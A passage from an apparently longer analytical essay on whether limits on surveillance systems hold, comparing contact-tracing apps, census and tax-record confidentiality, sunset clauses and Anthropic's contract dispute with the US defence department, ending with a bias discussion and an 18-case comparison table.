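Most of the systems described so far grew beyond their original limits. But searching for examples of widening mostly turns up systems that widened, so the exceptions need examining too. Pandemic contact tracing is a good place to start, because many governments built systems for the same purpose within a few months and protected the data in different ways.

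### Contact tracing in three designs

Contact-tracing apps used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal. Each phone broadcast a changing code and stored the codes of phones nearby. If someone tested positive, the system could warn people who had been near them. The designs differed mainly in who could match the codes to names.

In Singapore, when an infected user of the government's app, TraceTogether, uploaded the stored codes, health officials could match them to phone numbers. In June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the data would be used only for contact tracing. Another minister told Parliament in January 2021 that police could also obtain it for criminal investigations, because the Criminal Procedure Code gave them a general power to demand data. Balakrishnan then said he "had not thought of" that law when he made his promise, as Mothership (2021) reported.

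After a public outcry, Parliament passed a law the next month that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who broke the rules faced up to two years in prison, and the government would have to return to Parliament to add more uses, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore limits police use of TraceTogether contact-tracing data*. The government kept the police exception because it thought contact data might help to stop an attack when time was short. The law allowed more uses of the data than the minister had promised, but far fewer than the police's existing powers did.

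The police seem to have had little need for the data. In *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, the home affairs minister, Shanmugam, said they had requested it only once, to investigate a murder in May 2020.

Australia's app, COVIDSafe, also stored uploaded contacts centrally. It launched in April 2020 under temporary rules, and within three weeks Parliament had made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use the data for almost anything except contact tracing. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), noted in its *COVIDSafe Assessment 4* that the app's rules on keeping and deleting data overrode other laws. A general police power therefore could not override the promised limits on the data, which is what had happened in Singapore.

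Official reviews found faults but no serious misuse. The OAIC's *COVIDSafe Report November 2021–May 2022* criticised the lack of measures to prevent the use of registration data that users had asked to delete but that could not be deleted immediately. In 2020, the inspector-general overseeing the intelligence agencies found that they had picked up some app data by accident while lawfully collecting other material, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. The health minister ended the programme in August 2022, and the OAIC confirmed that his department had deleted everything in the national data store.

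The limit held, but it was hardly tested, because the app produced so little data that police had little reason to want it. Information Age's headline was *10m COVIDSafe app pings just 779 cases*, and by the government's count the app found only 17 close contacts whom human contact tracers had missed.

Apple and Google built a third design into their phones' operating systems. Each phone kept its own record of the codes it had received. An infected user could publish the codes their phone had sent out, and other phones downloaded the list and checked for matches themselves. The health authority learned that somebody had tested positive but not whom they had met, so it had no list of contacts to give the police.

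In 2021 researchers found that Android phones wrote some of the codes to a log that certain preinstalled apps could read, a flaw Google then fixed. The system was still useful with its privacy protections in place. A study in *Nature* estimated that the app for England and Wales, which used this system, prevented roughly 300,000 to 600,000 infections in its first three months.

In April 2021 the companies also enforced their own limit on a government, blocking an update that would have made the same app ask infected users to upload the list of places they had visited. Health officials had a reasonable purpose, and users would have had to agree to the upload. The block protected privacy, but it is uncomfortable that two companies decided what an elected government could do with its own app.

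Comparisons within a single country are more revealing because the police and the pandemic were the same. In Western Australia, police investigating a murder obtained records from SafeWA, a state app that people used to check in at shops and restaurants. The ban covering COVIDSafe did not apply to SafeWA, so the state had to pass its own law in 2021 to stop the practice. In Germany that year, police in Mainz obtained 21 people's details from a check-in app called Luca, although the law already forbade this. Germany's official warning app, built on the Apple and Google system, held no such records for police to obtain.

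The German case suggests that not collecting data protects people better than forbidding its use. Not collecting it is possible only if the system can do its job without the data, as it could when warning people about an infection. Investigating a terrorist network may require the data.

### Census answers and tax returns

A census has to collect names and addresses, so its confidentiality depends on law. The US census shows how such a law can fail and how it can last. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the duration of the war. The Census Bureau had already supplied neighbourhood counts that helped the army round up Japanese Americans. In 1943 it gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer published the evidence for that disclosure in 2007, after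 the bureau had denied for decades that it had named anyone.

The suspension ended in 1947, and Congress later strengthened the protection. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could still demand companies' own copies of their census forms, and Congress protected those copies the following year. A census employee who reveals a person's answers now risks five years in prison. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that the Patriot Act, including Section 215, did not override census confidentiality, reasoning that Congress would have had to do so explicitly.

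Census law protects individual answers but not statistics about groups. In 2002 and 2003 the Census Bureau gave counts of people of Arab ancestry, by city and postcode, to officials who later became part of the Department of Homeland Security. Sharing the counts was legal, and the figures were already public, but it alarmed many Arab Americans, and the bureau tightened its procedures. No later disclosure of named answers like the one in 1943 has come to light, though that one stayed hidden for 64 years.

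Until the 1970s, presidents could open tax records to other agencies by order. After Richard Nixon's White House tried to use tax information against political opponents, Congress made returns confidential in 1976. It wrote a long list of exceptions into the same section of the law, including one for investigations of crimes unrelated to tax.

In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement based on that exception. ICE could send the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) the names of people under criminal investigation for staying in the country after a removal order, and receive their current addresses. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied them for about 47,000.

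The government argued that the statute plainly allows disclosure for criminal investigations. A judge in Washington refused to block the agreement in May 2025, before the transfer, ruling that it was lawful on its face. In November another judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, halted the sharing. The law requires an agency to supply the taxpayer's address with its request, a safeguard against fishing for information about people the agency cannot identify. In February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law more than 42,000 times by answering requests that lacked a proper address. The same week, an appeals court upheld the first judge's refusal to block the agreement.

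Unauthorised immigrants had filed tax returns for years, partly because the IRS assured them that immigration officers would not see the returns. Officials changed that without a new statute, by applying an existing exception on a scale that nobody had tried before. The courts intervened only after ICE had the addresses.

### Whether expiry dates lead to review

Section 215 and Section 702 both lapsed when Congress failed to renew them, but sunset clauses are a weaker limit than these two cases suggest. Of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance provisions originally set to expire in 2005, Congress made 14 permanent in 2006.

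Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act is a similar case. Parliament rushed it through in 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The act needed renewal every six months at first and later every year, and Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent law in 2000. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who introduced the act, later wrote that he would have been horrified to learn how long it would last.

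Scholars who have studied sunset clauses tend to be sceptical of them. John Finn compared anti-terrorism laws in several countries in *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010) and concluded that expiry dates had done little to improve debate. Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams reached a similar conclusion about Australia in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012). They argued that legislators need a proper review before the deadline if they are to do more than renew the power.

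Australia's experience later gave some support to that advice. In 2003 Australia allowed its domestic intelligence agency to detain people for questioning, even if they were not suspects. The law had a three-year sunset clause, but Parliament extended the power several times although the agency never used it to detain anyone. Independent reviewers recommended repeal, and Parliament abolished the power in 2020. Reconsidering it also gave the government a chance to extend another power, and the same act lowered the minimum age for compulsory questioning from 16 to 14.

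A sunset clause forces a vote but does not give legislators new information. The two US lapses came after leaks, court rulings and audits had turned many members of Congress against the programmes. A sunset clause probably works best if an independent body must publish figures on a power's use well before the deadline.

### A surveillance limit in a defence contract

Contracts can forbid surveillance that the law allows. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, tried to remove such a limit from its agreement with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history.

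Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic relaxed many of its usual rules for them and allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The first argument is strong, because a program that can read and combine millions of records makes the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers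 far more revealing. A contract limited to lawful uses would permit this kind of analysis until Congress changed the law.

The department objected to a supplier having a say in military decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other companies "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael said the company had suggested that officials call it in real time to ask for an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department, arguing that a supplier of essential technology creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. That concern is reasonable, and the department could have addressed it by choosing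 another supplier. Amodei had offered to help it switch.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. It refused, and that afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. The formal designation followed in early March.

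OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the main terms, which allow use for "all lawful purposes". On 2 March the parties added a clause that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking through purchased data.

OpenAI argues its version protects people better than Anthropic's did. It runs the models on its own cloud systems with its own classifiers, so it can check for violations, which Anthropic could not. It also says the contract ties the limit to the relevant laws as they stand today, so a later change in those laws would not loosen it. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* asks what the words "intentional" and "deliberate" mean for Americans whose data turns up incidentally in a large collection.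 Americans' messages ended up in the Section 702 databases this way. A search for an American by name would probably count as deliberate tracking under the new clause, but a search for patterns across everyone's records might not.

Anthropic challenged its designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against it for its public criticism, had denied it a fair hearing, and had no evidence that the company would sabotage its models. She noted that Michael had written to Amodei the day after the formal decision that they were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic.

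On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the second law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic can't switch off a model it has delivered, but it shapes each new version through training, and the department will need new versions. The judges also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

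On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The second designation stands until a court decides otherwise.

Anthropic kept its limit but lost the customer the limit was meant to restrain. The judges ruled on how the government could treat a supplier that refused its terms, not on whether the government may use AI to watch Americans. If the D.C. Circuit's decision survives, the next company to insist on such a clause will know that it could lose more than one contract by refusing, since the label also keeps its products out of other contractors' defence work.

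### The case against a ratchet

Many writers describe emergency powers as a ratchet, meaning that governments gain powers in each crisis and never fully give them back. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two US law professors, challenged this idea in *Terror in the Balance* (2007).

American history does not fit the prediction that freedoms lost in a crisis are never restored. The United States suspended important rights in the Civil War and imprisoned critics of the First World War, yet by the late 20th century Americans had stronger protection for speech and for criminal defendants than before either war. If every crisis had left a permanent loss, Americans should have had little freedom left by 2001.

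They also ask for a mechanism that explains why change is easier in one direction. Supporters of the ratchet theory often say that people get used to new powers or that laws are hard to repeal, but people also get used to their freedoms, and the same inertia makes new powers hard to pass. Finally, a power may outlast a crisis because it proved useful, in which case keeping it would be sensible.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that emergency powers only grow. The stronger protection of census data after the war supports it, as does the EU court's annulment of the Data Retention Directive. The reply is less convincing against a narrower claim about surveillance systems. Volokh's point about cost applies in only one direction, because a camera network makes it cheaper to add a use, but nothing comparable makes it cheaper to give one up. This explains why there is pressure to add uses,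 but doesn't show how often they are added.

### Why the known cases exaggerate

Counting published examples is not enough to estimate how often monitoring widens, because journalists and researchers write about a system when something happens to it. A database that police never ask for rarely makes the news.

Published cases could make expansion look much more common than it is. In a hypothetical set of 100 monitoring systems, 20 expand beyond their original purpose, and writers cover 80 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the rest. The published cases would then include 16 systems that expanded and 8 that did not, so the rate of expansion would appear to be 67 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

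| | Systems | Share that writers cover | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Did not widen | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Total | 100 | | 24 |

A reader who understood all 24 published cases correctly would still overestimate how often monitoring systems widen, because 16 of those cases (two in three) widened, while the true rate is one in five.

Readers can correct for this if they know the difference in coverage. In the example, the odds of widening among known cases are two to one, and writers are eight times as likely to cover a system that widened. Dividing the odds by eight gives one to four, or a true rate of 20 per cent. If writers were only twice as likely to cover such systems, the same 24 cases would imply a true rate of 50 per cent. Nobody appears to have measured the difference in coverage for real surveillance systems, so the published cases are compatible with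 either figure.

Secrecy causes an error in the opposite direction. Hardly anyone outside the government could have counted the NSA's collection of phone records as a case of widening before 2013, or the wartime census disclosure before 2007. If many systems widen without outsiders learning of it, writers cover a smaller share of the systems that widen than the example assumes, and the true rate is higher. Selection bias therefore makes the rate uncertain, but does not by itself show that widening is rare.

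### Comparing the cases

The table sets out 18 cases by five features that might affect whether a limit holds. It simplifies all of them.

| Case | Wording of purpose | Stored data | Outside demand | Independent review | Expiry date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish preventive surveillance | Listed crimes | Targets' communications | Police | Courts | At first | Widened |
| Section 215 phone records | Broad ("relevant") | Bulk call records | NSA | Secret court | Yes | Widened, then mostly reversed |
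| Section 702 | Broad | Messages | FBI | Secret court, audits | Yes | Widened, partly narrowed, lapsed |
| EU data retention | Serious crime | Everyone's traffic data | Police | EU court | No | Annulled, later partly allowed |
| EU message scanning | Child abuse | Flagged messages | Governments | Data protection authorities | Yes | Renewed, with narrower scope |
| British web filter | Voluntary scheme | List of pages | Film studios, brands | Courts | No | Widened |
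| Flock cameras | Marketing | Car sightings | ICE, distant police | Little | No | Widened |
| French AI video | Eight events | Mostly live footage | Government | Expert committee | Yes | Widened to more places |
| Truck logs, government use | Working hours only | Yes | Little known | Courts | No | Held |
| Truck logs, employers' use | Productivity allowed | Yes | Managers, insurers | Little | No | Spread with the mandate |
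| Anthropic's Clio | Safety and research | Chats | Researchers | Privacy audit | No | Widened modestly |
| OpenAI's police referrals | Company criteria | Chats | Politicians, victims' families | None known | No | Threshold lowered |
| TraceTogether | Promise, then law | Uploaded contacts | Police | Little | End of pandemic | Widened, then restricted |
| COVIDSafe | Criminal ban on other uses | Uploaded contacts | Little | Privacy regulator | End of pandemic | Held |
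| Apple and Google system | Fixed in software | No central contact list | Health officials | Outside researchers | No | Held |
| US census answers | Criminal ban on other uses | Everyone's answers | Secret Service, FBI | Courts | No | Broken in wartime, held since |
| US tax records | Ban with exceptions | Everyone's returns | ICE | Courts | No | Widened, partly blocked |
| Anthropic's defence contract | Contract term | Held by the department | Defense Department | Courts, on the penalty only | Contract period | Department changed supplier |

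Outside demand is the factor most clearly associated with expansion. In nearly every system that expanded, someone other than the original users wanted the data or equipment and had the power to get it. Vague wording was also common in these cases, as was non-binding wording, such as a minister's promise or a company's marketing.

Where limits held, either the rule named the permitted use and excluded all others, as with COVIDSafe, the modern census and the government's use of truck logs, or there was no central list to reuse. A precise ban isn't enough if its exceptions are broad, as was the case with the tax records.

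Expiry dates and independent review don't separate the two groups well. Six surveillance powers or programmes that widened or survived renewal had an expiry date or a planned end, and courts reviewed several of those that widened. Such safeguards may still help, because legislators tend to add them to the powers that worry them most, just as hospitals give the most treatment to the sickest patients.

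The same problem affects the other features. Parliament may have found it easy to forbid police use of COVIDSafe because the police had little interest in it, in which case weak demand would explain both the strict law and the good outcome. Safeguards also tend to come together. A government that cares about privacy may write a precise law, appoint a regulator and delete the data afterwards, and the table cannot show which of these steps mattered.

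Eighteen cases are too few to separate the effects of five features statistically. The features could combine in 32 ways even if each were a simple yes or no. The cases are also not independent, because several involve the same agencies or companies. Judging the outcomes takes some discretion, and anyone filling in the table already knows how each case ended.

A better study would list every monitoring system that a country set up in a given year, record each one's limits at the start, and check every system a decade later, including those nobody had written about. The evidence on contact-tracing apps comes closest to this, but the strongest of it comes from a few comparisons within one country, where police obtained names from one app and could not have obtained them from another.
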